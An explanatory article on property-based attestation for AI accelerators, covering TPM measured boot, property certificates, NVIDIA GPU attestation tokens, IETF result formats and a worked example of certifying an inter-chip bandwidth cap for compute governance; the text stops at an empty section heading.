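# Property-Based Attestation for AI Chips

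## Background: from exact measurements to certified properties

Property-based attestation lets a computing device show a remote party that it behaves in a certain way, without showing exactly which software it runs. In ordinary attestation, the device signs a report about its hardware, settings and firmware (the low-level code that runs on the device itself), which identifies the firmware down to the last bit. A property-based scheme replaces that exact identification with a certified statement, such as "this chip runs approved firmware with its bandwidth cap switched on". Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and IBM's Zurich laboratory proposed the idea for personal computers in 2004. Its use on AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, is still largely a proposal.

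### How attestation works

Attestation relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A measurement is a hash that a device computes and records of its own firmware or settings. A configuration is the exact combination of firmware and settings that a set of measurements identifies.

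The device takes these measurements as it starts up, in a procedure called measured boot. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) describes this procedure for a computer with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small tamper-resistant security chip. Startup begins with a block of code that everyone trusts by default. This block hashes the next piece of code and stores the hash in a protected register inside the TPM before running that code. Each piece does the same for the next, up to the operating system.

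Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend the register, by a rule that Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, give as follows:

new value = SHA1(old value | measurement)

SHA1 is the hash function that TPMs used at the time, and the bar means that the TPM joins the two strings before hashing them. Suppose the third program in the chain is malicious. The second program has already put the malicious program's hash into the register before starting it. The malicious program can add more entries, but it cannot remove its own. Measured boot therefore guarantees that the register will not match the expected value after bad code runs, but, as Poritz and colleagues point out, it does not stop that code from running.

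To check a device, the remote party sends it a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The TPM uses a protected key to sign the register values and the nonce, and a separate certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The device returns this signed report with a log of the components it loaded, so the remote party can reconstruct the chain. The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could save a good report, install altered firmware, and answer every later request with the saved report.

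The last step is to compare the device's measurements with reference values, the known-good measurements that the vendor usually publishes. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses the current standard names for the parties. The attester is the device. The verifier checks the report and passes the result to the relying party, who decides what to do about it. An endorser, typically the hardware vendor, vouches for the device's signing key, and a reference value provider, typically the software vendor, supplies the known-good measurements. With an AI chip, one company may hold several of these roles. NVIDIA, for example, makes the chips, publishes reference values for them and runs an attestation service that checks the reports. In AI governance, the relying party would be a regulator, either a national agency or a treaty body.

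### What a matching hash does not establish

A match shows the verifier that the device started with exactly the file the vendor named, but not what that file does. Imamura describes a program's hash as "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee", and attributes the point to the 2004 Bochum work.

How much this matters depends on what else the verifier has access to. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the verifier can read the code, compile it and compute the reference value independently. If only the compiled program is public, the verifier can still hash it and study it. If the firmware is closed and proprietary, the verifier receives only a hash from the vendor and has to trust the vendor about everything else, including the absence of a backdoor. A regulator cannot tell from the hash alone whether a chip enforces a bandwidth cap, so somebody has to examine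 the firmware and connect the hash to the behavior.

### The case against reporting exact configurations

Sadeghi and Stüble went further in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), arguing that exact reports cause harm as well as leave things out. They began with discrimination between products. A company that sends films to home computers would, in theory, have to analyze every operating system at every patch level to decide which ones protect the film. In practice, it would approve a few mainstream configurations and refuse the rest. A Linux user would then lose access even if their machine protected the film equally well, and large vendors could deliberately cause this exclusion.

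Exact reports also help attackers, because anyone who receives or observes one learns precisely which hardware and software the machine has and can look up the known weaknesses without probing it.

Their complaint about updates concerns sealing, a TPM function that encrypts data so that the TPM releases it only when the machine is in one named configuration. A security patch changes the measurements, so the patched machine can no longer open its own sealed data. Moving a backup to a second machine fails for the same reason, even when that machine meets every requirement the first one did.

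Poritz and colleagues made a similar argument the same year, based on scalability, privacy and openness. They also conceded that exact reports work well where machines have few, stable configurations, as in a centrally managed company network. Chen and colleagues later put more emphasis on the number of possible configurations, which grows exponentially with patches, compiler options and software versions. Ten optional patches that users can combine freely give 1,024 configurations, and three compiler settings and five versions raise that to 15,360. *Secure Operations on Tree-Formed Verification Data* (2010) says the verifier must know all configurations of all machines, at all times if the machines change, and calls giving meaning to attestation reports one of the biggest open problems in trusted computing.

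These complaints apply unevenly to AI chips. Many devices accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so a given accelerator probably has tens of valid firmware builds rather than thousands. This is similar to the company network that the IBM researchers exempted. The number of valid combinations grows if the report also covers settings, drivers and the host computer's software. The concern about attackers is probably more serious than it was for home computers, because exact reports from a whole fleet would show the recipient which data centers run unpatched firmware.

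### Properties and property certificates

Sadeghi and Stüble's solution was to report the properties that the verifier wanted to know about. They define a property only informally, as an aspect of a platform's behavior judged against certain requirements, such as security requirements. Their examples differ in how abstract they are. One is that a machine strictly separates its processes from each other, and another is that it has built-in measures that conform to privacy law. Many different configurations can have the same property. Sadeghi and Stüble left out of scope how to establish that a configuration has a given property, which is much of the difficulty of building a real scheme.

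An ideal security chip would look at a configuration and work out its properties unaided. Sadeghi and Stüble considered this difficult, if not impossible, in practice, so they brought in a trusted third party, here called the certifier. The certifier examines a configuration and signs a property certificate, which they write as

cert(sk, S, P)

where sk is the certifier's secret signing key, S is the configuration and P is the property. The certificate states that S has P. It exists before anyone asks for attestation, and the certifier can stay offline afterwards.

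In the simplest version, the remote party sends the device a nonce, the property it wants to see, and the public key of a certifier it trusts. A component called the translator then checks that the certificate has that certifier's valid signature, that it lists the requested property, and that its configuration matches the one the device measured at startup. If all three checks pass, the translator signs a verdict containing the property and the nonce but not the configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble would build the translator into the TPM or into trusted software on the same machine. Poritz and colleagues call theirs a verification proxy and also allow it to be a separate computer. Other versions use zero-knowledge protocols, which let a device prove that a valid certificate covers its configuration without revealing the configuration.

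The remote party no longer needs a list of acceptable hashes, but it now depends on the certifier. The device's owner depends on it too, because the remote party may refuse service if the certifier withholds a certificate. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore wanted misbehavior by the certifier to be detectable. They also wanted a way to revoke certificates when someone finds a bug, but had no satisfying answer. The simple option was to use short validity periods, which they said was a poor solution.

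A property certificate also inherits a weakness of measured boot. Measurements describe the state of the device at startup. If an attacker alters the firmware while it runs, the measurements stay the same, the certificate still matches and the verdict is wrong. Sadeghi and Stüble explicitly assumed that such tampering does not occur, and added that the operating systems of the time did not satisfy this assumption.

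In *Property-based Remote Attestation*, a January 2005 commentary on the proposal, Bechtold wondered whether any scheme of this kind would be used outside research papers. For data-center chips, the work is still at the research stage. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) applies the idea to accelerators because they are highly programmable and a malicious cloud operator could load harmful configurations onto them. In that design, a security component on the device writes a preset value into the registers to represent the correct execution of a property. Imamura's October 2026 system links source code to the results of automated audits without disclosing the code. It is a proof of concept that runs a security scanner on Python scripts.

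### Why AI governance would want certified properties

A regulator that has set a rule for AI chips wants to know whether a chip obeys it. The other parties have reasons to disclose nothing more. A vendor may not want outsiders to learn about unreleased builds, an operator may not want to reveal how far behind it is on patches, and a state that hosts a data center may want to keep both facts from a rival. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for chips to produce verifiable reports about AI training, and names leaked trade secrets and increased government surveillance as the dangers to guard against.

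The most developed setting for such reports is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, auditable chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors the data going in and out, and signs claims about it. If anyone opens the enclosure, the device erases its signing key. The processors would combine detailed records from many chips into an abstract claim, for example that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without giving the actual figure. The device is meant to take the place of an inspector. The argument is that rival states will not accept limits unless they can check on each other, that existing ways of checking expose too much,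 and that no inspector exists whom all of them would trust.

Most flexHEG claims concern the work a chip has done, not its firmware version, but they are only as reliable as the guarantee processor's firmware. The proposal suggests compulsory firmware updates, perhaps every three months. A state relying on exact measurements would have to examine the new firmware and revise its list after each update. With property certificates, the certifier would do that work instead. The proposal also calls for fully open-source designs, so the code would not be secret, but a certificate could still hide which chips run which version.

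Agreement on a design would take time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect existing commercial security chips to fall short because their makers planned for attackers weaker than a hostile state. They think suspicious governments may insist on a new, jointly developed design. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment. But they roughly estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Firmware changes would be quicker but would rely on whatever security the chips already have.

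As of early December 2026, no government is known to run a property-based attestation scheme for AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that official interest in the United States centers on where chips are. The closest system in use is Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. On November 30, NVIDIA said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that the company would require AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use it. The announcement does not mention certified firmware properties.

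The Chip Security Act, a pending US bill, has a similar focus. The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying whether they have been illegally diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that this could be done through inspections, location signals or "company attestations", which seems to mean declarations by a company rather than signed reports from a chip. The act is one of three chip bills that senators may add to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signaled support for a slate of chip measures on December 3, so they were not yet law.

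### A running example

In this invented example, a vendor sells one type of accelerator with six firmware builds. A rule requires a cap on the bandwidth between chips, because training the largest models depends on fast links among many of them. Each build has a security version number (SVN), a counter that the vendor raises when an update fixes a security flaw, so all builds between two such fixes share the same number. For simplicity, the build alone determines the configuration. An operator runs a fleet of 1,000 chips.

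| Build | Bandwidth cap | SVN | Chips in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enforced | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | enforced | 2 | 300 |
| 3 | enforced | 2 | 400 |
| 4 | enforced | 3 | 200 |
| 5 | absent | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | debug build, for testing only | n/a | 0 |

Under ordinary attestation, the regulator receives 1,000 reports and can sort them by build into groups of 100, 300, 400 and 200. It learns how far the operator has got with its updates, but still has to find out from someone else which builds enforce the cap. Under a property-based scheme, the certifier examines the builds and signs four certificates, for builds 1 to 4. The regulator then receives 1,000 identical verdicts that the cap is in force. If the operator moves its 300 chips from build 2 to build 3, the verdicts stay the same. The SVN could not be used to tell whether the cap is in force, because builds 4 and 5 both have SVN 3 but only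 build 4 has the cap.

Later, a researcher finds a flaw in build 1 that lets a user lift the cap. The certificate for build 1 is now wrong, although the certifier signed it in good faith and nothing on the chips has changed. 900 chips should pass and 100 should fail, but all 1,000 will keep passing until the certifier withdraws the certificate and the translator stops accepting it.

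## What current AI accelerators report

A property-based scheme would start from the evidence that AI chips already produce, and NVIDIA's is the best documented. Most AI computation runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), and NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have supported attestation since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA built the feature for confidential computing, in which a customer rents hardware from a cloud provider and wants proof that the provider cannot read or alter the customer's data.

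This technology is already deployed. NVIDIA's *Releases* dates the general launch of its attestation service to July 2023. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Apple's system for private AI requests would extend to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs with this protection. However, the evidence from confidential computing was designed for customers who choose the software and distrust the company that hosts it. A regulator would use it to check an operator it distrusts, who may both choose the software and hold the chips.

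### One attestation, step by step

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, traces the attestation procedure on the H100. The verifier first checks that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique key into every GPU during manufacture, and a chain of five certificates links the key that signs reports to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two of the certificates come from the GPU and three from the driver, the software on the host computer that controls the GPU. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier substitutes its own copy. It then checks the signatures along the chain and uses NVIDIA's online revocation service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

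Next, the verifier requests a signed report and checks its signature and nonce. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Another block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions.

The verifier uses those versions to determine which reference values to fetch. NVIDIA keeps these values in reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed lists that it generates whenever it builds a new driver or vBIOS (the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board). The verifier downloads one RIM for the driver and one for the vBIOS. It checks their format, signatures and certificates, again including revocation, and then compares each record in the report with the allowed values in the RIMs. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails attestation.

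A customer can run these checks locally or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service in the cloud. The service returns signed tokens in a standard format, the Entity Attestation Token, made up of named statements called claims. According to NVIDIA, one token gives the result for the whole request, and each GPU or switch has its own token with the details.

Because the version numbers in the report determine which manifests are used, a match shows only that the GPU runs an unaltered copy of the version it reports. An old driver with known flaws would also pass, unless NVIDIA had revoked the manifest's certificate or the customer had added a rule about versions.

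The result also depends on the verifier's rules. NVIDIA marks the manifests of pre-release drivers with a revocation status called "certificate hold". Its attestation service used to pass GPUs that ran these drivers. Since December 2024, it has failed them unless the customer opts in, so a GPU that had passed could start failing without any change to the GPU.

### Properties, versions and identifiers

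Version 3.0 of the token format has 31 claims for each GPU, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists. Twenty of them concern individual steps of the check, such as whether the verifier could download the driver manifest. Several others are housekeeping, such as the nonce and the name of the token's issuer. These are the ones that matter most for a property-based scheme:

| Group | Claim | Content |
|---|---|---|
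| Coarse property | measres | whether the measurements match the manifests |
| Coarse property | secboot | whether secure boot is on |
| Coarse property | dbgstat | whether the GPU's debug facilities are on |
| Exact version | x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | driver version, such as 550.90.07 |
| Exact version | x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | vBIOS version, such as 96.00.9F.00.01 |
| Device identity | ueid | an identifier for the individual GPU |

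The first three are already properties, though weak ones. Secure boot, for example, makes the GPU refuse firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, but Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can still contain vulnerabilities.

Like a property verdict, the token has no measurement hash in any of its 31 claims, but its two version strings reveal most of the same information. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* publicly lists the supported combinations of GPU, vBIOS and driver, so it is easy to work out the configuration from the strings. An older token format disclosed even more because, when a GPU failed, NVIDIA's service could include both the measured and the expected values of the records that did not match.

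The identifier is harder to leave out of the report, because without some way to tell chips apart, a regulator could not stop an operator from using one compliant chip to produce reports for a hundred others. But the identifier and the version strings together give the regulator a patch history for every chip.

If the vendor in the running example publishes manifests for builds 1 to 5, all five would produce a successful measres, including build 5, which has no bandwidth cap. Only the version string would distinguish build 5 from build 4. The dbgstat claim might reveal build 6 if that build turns on the debug facilities. The regulator would receive 1,000 tokens with a successful measres but would still need a table showing which versions enforce the cap.

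None of the token's claims covers a governance property, such as a bandwidth limit, a cap on computation or the kind of work the chip has done. The closest is x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis, an optional list of the interfaces between a GPU and the NVSwitch chips that connect it to other GPUs in the same server. This list could help show which connections exist, but it doesn't include their speeds.

Today's token therefore looks much like a property verdict, in that a verifier has compared the measurements with a list and signed the result. But the result shows only whether the measurements match NVIDIA's manifests, not how the chip behaves, and no independent certifier has examined the firmware.

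Removing the versions would be the easier part. The overall token has only six claims: the format version, the issuer, the subject, the nonce, the result, and hashes of the separate device tokens. An operator could in principle show a regulator only the overall token and withhold the device tokens. The regulator would then learn that a group of GPUs had passed NVIDIA's check, but not which versions they ran. NVIDIA would still learn each GPU's identity, which its privacy notice says the service collects.

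### What the measurements cover

NVIDIA lists six kinds of measured component:

- fixed hardware configuration
- firmware and vBIOS
- the state of the hardware after initialization
- settings and states while the GPU runs
- microcode (low-level firmware) that comes with the driver
- "signed opaque data"

NVIDIA describes the last item only as signed proprietary data structures used in attestation. A verifier can confirm that the data matches the manifest but cannot learn from the match what the data means. A bandwidth setting could plausibly fall under the fixed configuration or the running state, but the list is too general to tell.

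NVIDIA is more specific about its network cards. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists every measurement in the ConnectX-7 manifest in a table. The first entry is the version of the measurement format, and the other four are hashes of the firmware at successive boot levels. A certifier would want a similar table for a GPU's 64 records.

Exact measurements can also change for harmless reasons. Some Hopper GPUs have faulty memory channels, which NVIDIA can switch off permanently by setting fuses, tiny one-time switches in the chip. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements are different. In an advisory, NVIDIA warned that these GPUs might fail attestation with five driver versions, and told customers to upgrade to version 550.127.05 or later. NVIDIA stressed that these failures do not indicate a security problem. A property-based scheme would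 need the same correction, because the certifier would also have to cover the repaired configuration.

The word "driver" in the manifests is misleading, because NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating system. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel module. According to the thread, the GPU signs measurements of its vBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The user concluded that checking the kernel module would require attestation of the CPU side.

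If the kernel driver enforced a bandwidth cap, an operator could remove the cap and still obtain a passing GPU attestation token. The GPU's hardware or measured firmware would therefore have to enforce the cap, or the scheme would have to attest the host's software too.

Gu and colleagues tested how much outsiders can find out about the system behind the measurements. They modified the kernel module, the system's only open-source component, to record its exchanges with the GPU. They also read the entire 16-megabyte control register space of two H100s, one in confidential mode and one in normal mode, using about 4.2 million reads per GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which supports NVIDIA's statement that a firewall hides most registers from the host. But 1,042 positions returned other values, and the researchers could not determine what most of them were for because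 NVIDIA does not document them.

The researchers found weaknesses. For example, message headers between the driver and the GPU were unencrypted, so an attacker on the host could often infer which type of command was running. They could not determine which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations give conflicting accounts. They also could not learn how NVIDIA installs or updates the firmware of SEC2, one of the GPU's processors, so they offered a reasoned guess about how it starts securely. A certifier with no inside access would face the same limits.

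The H100's threat model also excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections to its memory, on the grounds that this is highly impractical. This fits Aarne and Petrie's expectation that commercial security chips would be inadequate against a hostile state.

### Combined results for CPUs and GPUs

In July 2026, engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA proposed a single token that would combine the CPU and GPU results (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). It would cover an Intel CPU, the customer's protected virtual machine and one or more NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The customer would use the token to decide whether to release a secret, such as a decryption key, to the machine.

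The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. This version expires on January 20, 2027. In the previous version, from May, Kostal and colleagues named many of the virtual machine's claims after Azure, but most of those names are now general.

Each part of the token can have two containers, one for evidence claims, which the verifier copies from the device's evidence, and one for verifier claims, which the verifier produces itself. For the CPU, the evidence claims include hashes and security version numbers, and the verifier claims include whether the platform is up to date. For the GPU, the only evidence claims are the manufacturer and model, and all claims about signatures, certificates and manifests are verifier claims.

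A property verdict would belong with the verifier claims. Keeping these separate from the evidence claims would help a regulator trace an error, because a false evidence claim points to the device or its signing key, while a false verifier claim points to the reference values or the verifier's rules. The separation would not keep versions or identities secret, because the token can include the manifest's identifier, the GPU's public key and even all the raw evidence.

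For its summary judgments, the draft uses a trustworthiness vector from another IETF draft, known as AR4SI. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, define eight aspects that a verifier can judge: the device's identity, its configuration, its executables, its file system, its hardware, the visibility of its running memory, the protection of its stored secrets, and the sources of its data. The verifier gives each aspect a number from -128 to 127, which falls into one of four tiers:

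| Tier | Standard codes | Non-standard codes |
|---|---|---|
| None (no judgment) | 0, 1 and -1 | |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | -2 to -32 |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | -33 to -96 |
| Contraindicated (untrustworthy) | 96 to 127 | -97 to -128 |

For configuration, 2 means a known and approved configuration, 3 means no known vulnerabilities, and 32 means known vulnerabilities. If several codes apply, the verifier must choose one from the worst tier. The vector is therefore a general format for coarse properties. For example, two GPUs with different firmware can both receive a 2 for executables, so the customer does not need to understand either build.

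None of the eight aspects concerns limits on what a chip may do, but later documents can define more, so a regulator could propose one for bandwidth. The verifier should publish the types of evaluation it performs, but Voit and colleagues treat proof of how it reached a particular judgment as out of scope. They also expect results to identify the device's hardware and specific firmware, which conflicts with hiding the firmware version. They acknowledge the tension: evidence may be private, but hiding it "could devalue any resulting appraisal". The May 2026 version of AR4SI is on the IETF's standards track and is set to expire on November 19, 2026.

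The sample token in Kostal and colleagues' draft shows how much a summary can leave out. The overall status and the status of every part are "affirming", but the CPU's details give its platform status as "OutOfDate" and list two Intel security advisories. The CPU's hardware code is still 2, although AR4SI has a separate code, 32, for genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities. The GPU's details list the fuses and some of the firmware as "unmatched", meaning that the verifier found no reference values for them. The GPU's executables code is also 2, which is supposed to mean that only approved code has loaded.

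The sample seems to be an illustration, not the output of a real machine, because its model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while its component list describes a GB100, a Blackwell chip. Even so, a regulator who read only the top line would miss both problems. The token names the policies the verifier applied, so a regulator could at least insist on a policy that treats outdated or unmatched components as failures.

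The draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This also limits its use for AI governance, because those are the links that a bandwidth cap would restrict.

### Other chip makers

Although the draft is not yet final, Intel's Trust Authority service already offers combined attestation. It can check a protected virtual machine together with NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs (Intel, 2026).

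AMD has published less about its Instinct GPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's. In its brochure for the MI350 series, AMD (2025) lists secure boot and attestation based on DICE, a standard method for deriving a device's identity from its hardware and firmware. In its July 2026 announcement of the MI400 series, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but not attestation. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* explains individual measurements and reference files in more detail, but it covers the MA35D, an accelerator card outside the Instinct line.

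Google uses attestation for its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs its Gemini models on personal data from users' devices. A server in this system receives credentials only if its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Google. Its report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), explains that a central system called Borg Prime checks the protected servers' attestation reports and issues temporary tokens, which the servers use to trust each other.

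In form, this is closer to a property-based scheme than NVIDIA's service is, because a server relies on Borg Prime's conclusion instead of checking the other server's measurements itself. But Google designs the TPUs, sets the reference values and runs Borg Prime. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects well against malicious insiders, but not if Google as a whole decided to expose the data. Google publishes hashes of the application software in a public ledger, and in November 2025 it said future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

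## Writing a property precise enough to certify

"Bandwidth cap enabled" is too vague to certify. A vendor could satisfy it with a cap that covers only some of the chip's connections, averages traffic over a day, or switches off at a user's command a minute after startup. A certifier needs a statement precise enough that two competent examiners would agree on whether each build passes.

Early research offers little help with writing a precise property. Sadeghi and Stüble wrote in 2004 that even content providers, the companies they expected to demand such properties, could not specify them formally. Chen and colleagues said only that which properties are useful depends strongly on the use case.

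### Specifying the bandwidth cap

Suppose the accelerator in the running example has 18 direct links to other accelerators. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions, for a total of 900 GB/s. The chip also has a connection to its host computer that carries 128 GB/s. The regulator wants to hold each chip to 200 GB/s. A testable version of the property could look like this:

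| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Which connections? | every data connection that leaves the chip package, except those to the chip's own memory |
| What limit? | 200 GB/s, adding up all connections and both directions |
| Over what interval? | any period of one millisecond, so at most 0.2 GB in that time |
| Under which settings? | every operating mode that anyone other than the vendor can select |
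| Is debug access off? | yes, and nobody can turn it on without restarting the chip |
| Which other firmware can the chip run? | only builds that also enforce the cap |
| One chip or a cluster? | one chip |

The host connection has to count towards the limit. If the cap covered only the direct links, an operator could send extra traffic through the host computer and its network cards, and the chip could exchange 328 GB/s without breaking the rule. The limit also has to be defined either per direction or as a combined total, because 200 GB/s each way is 400 GB/s in total.

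A bandwidth cap of "200 GB/s" could mean 200 GB in each second or 0.2 GB in each millisecond. Because training traffic comes in bursts, the interval can determine whether the cap has any effect. Suppose a chip has to exchange 100 GB with other chips every two seconds, which takes about 0.1 seconds at full speed. The one-second cap would not slow this exchange, because 100 GB fits within the allowance. The one-millisecond cap would stretch it to 0.5 seconds.

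The requirement also applies to "any period" because fixed intervals would leave a loophole. With fixed one-second intervals, a chip could use one allowance at the end of a second and the next immediately afterwards, moving 400 GB in about 0.4 seconds.

Debug access lets an engineer change the chip's internal state directly. Someone with that access could overwrite the limit without changing the firmware, so the firmware's hash would stay the same.

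The requirement about other firmware exists because a verdict describes the chip at one moment. An operator could obtain a verdict, restart the chip with uncapped firmware, and restore the capped build before the next request. A common defense is to make the chip refuse any build whose SVN is below a stored minimum. With a minimum of 2, the chips in the running example could not go back to build 1, but a chip could still move from build 4 to build 5, which has the same SVN and no cap. To prevent this, the vendor could instead sign capped builds with a separate key and make these chips accept only that key.

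Limiting a whole cluster is harder. Eight chips in one server, each capped at 200 GB/s, could together send and receive 1,600 GB/s. If the regulator wanted to limit the server's outside traffic to 800 GB/s, it could cap each chip at 100 GB/s, but this would also slow traffic between chips inside the server. A direct limit on the server would require a complete list of its chips, a map of their connections and a way to add up their traffic, which flexHEG's guarantee processors could provide. Verdicts about single chips cannot replace the list, because they don't cover chips that the operator never reported.

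A property can also be too specific. If the regulator added "SVN of at least 3" to the requirements, only build 4 would pass, and every successful verdict would reveal the exact build. The same would happen if the property specified a particular version of the code that enforces the cap. The property should describe what the chip does and leave the method to the vendor, unless the regulator has a reason to restrict the method.

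### What a startup measurement can support

The requirements for the cap mix properties of several kinds, which need different evidence:

| Kind of property | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code | the firmware contains a working limiter | a startup measurement of the firmware and a property certificate |
| Settings | the limiter is on and set to 200 GB/s | a startup measurement of the settings, if nothing can change them later |
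| Hardware fuses | the chip accepts only the key for capped builds | a measurement of the fuses |
| Running behavior | the chip stayed under the limit all day | signed traffic records from the period itself |

Fuses are the easiest case because nobody can reset a blown fuse. The certifier must still check that blowing more fuses cannot weaken the restriction. Code is also fairly stable if the hardware protects the firmware's memory from changes. Chen and colleagues define a configuration as only the parts of the system that stay the same while it runs, which excludes a limit that the driver can rewrite at any time.

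A report signed with a new nonce can still contain a measurement that is weeks old. Suppose a chip measures its settings only at startup. It starts on Monday with a limit of 200 GB/s, and an administrator raises the limit to 1,000 GB/s on Tuesday. A report signed on Wednesday with a new nonce will still show 200 GB/s.

The simplest remedy is for the firmware to set the limit during startup and then block changes until the chip restarts, so the startup measurement stays accurate. If the vendor needs an adjustable limit, the chip has to read the current value each time it produces a report.

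Reading the current value still misses changes made between reports. If the regulator requests one report an hour, an operator who knows the schedule could raise the cap for most of that hour. The chip could close this gap by extending a protected register at every change, as measured boot does for every program. Raising and then lowering the cap would leave two entries that only a restart could erase, so the report would also need a count of restarts. Current TPMs include this count in their signed reports. Some research designs have the accelerator record the property itself.

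### Three ways to establish a property

Chen and colleagues list three ways to determine whether a machine has a property: code control, code analysis and delegation.

In code control, a trusted component forces the rest of the machine to behave as required, for example by checking the machine's inputs and outputs against those the property allows. One such component is SELinux, a part of the Linux operating system that enforces rules about what each program may do. The machine attests SELinux and its rules, and the verifier relies on them to restrain the other programs.

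This approach suits a bandwidth cap because a component at the edge of the chip can count all the traffic. The flexHEG guarantee processor would sit there. The certifier would then have to examine the limiter and confirm that no traffic can bypass it. The vendor could change the AI chip's other firmware without affecting the certificate.

Code analysis means examining the program itself. One form is proof-carrying code, in which the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program has the property and the recipient's software checks the proof. For the cap, the central statement to prove is short. If B(t) is the total amount of data that has crossed all the covered connections between startup and time t, then for every t:

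B(t + 1 ms) − B(t) ≤ 0.2 GB

A proof about the firmware would also need an accurate model of the hardware, including every path by which data can leave the chip. Outsiders could not build that model for the H100 because NVIDIA does not document most of the registers that Gu and colleagues found. Sadeghi and Stüble thought proof-carrying code might, in the long term, let a security component determine some properties on its own.

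Another form of code analysis runs programs inside a trusted virtual machine that checks them against a security policy. Chen and colleagues point out that the verifier still needs an exact measurement of the virtual machine. The verifier would also need an exact measurement of a bandwidth limiter. Code control and code analysis both reduce the amount of code that someone has to identify by its hash, but some code still has to be measured exactly.

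Delegation means relying on a property certificate. Chen and colleagues chose delegation for their protocol, partly because it worked with existing TPMs. But the certificate only passes on a conclusion, which the certifier still has to reach by analyzing or testing the firmware. A practical scheme for the bandwidth cap would probably combine all three methods, with a limiter to control the traffic, a certifier to examine the limiter, and a certificate for the regulator recording the result.

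### Shared property profiles

If every certifier wrote its own definition of a bandwidth cap, a regulator would have to study each one before relying on a verdict. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested collecting the required properties in a "Property Profile" that does not depend on any particular implementation. They imagined that content providers might publish one with all their requirements for a machine that plays protected films or music. They modeled the idea on the protection profiles of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A protection profile sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall, and laboratories evaluate individual products against it. Governments and companies already use protection profiles, but the property profile was only a brief suggestion.

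For AI chips, a regulator or standards body could publish the seven requirements for the bandwidth cap as version 1 of a profile. In the certificate cert(sk, S, P), P would be the profile's name and version number. Chips from different vendors could receive the same P, so the verdict would not have to reveal who made the chip. If the regulator later lowered the limit to 150 GB/s, it would publish version 2, and older certificates would still refer to version 1.

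The profile should also state which properties can substitute for others. Sadeghi and Stüble call two properties compatible if they have the same security-related behavior. A cap of 150 GB/s behaves differently from a cap of 200 GB/s, but it would satisfy a regulator who wanted at most 200 GB/s. A translator that accepted only exact matches would wrongly reject the chip with the stricter cap.

### What governments have asked for

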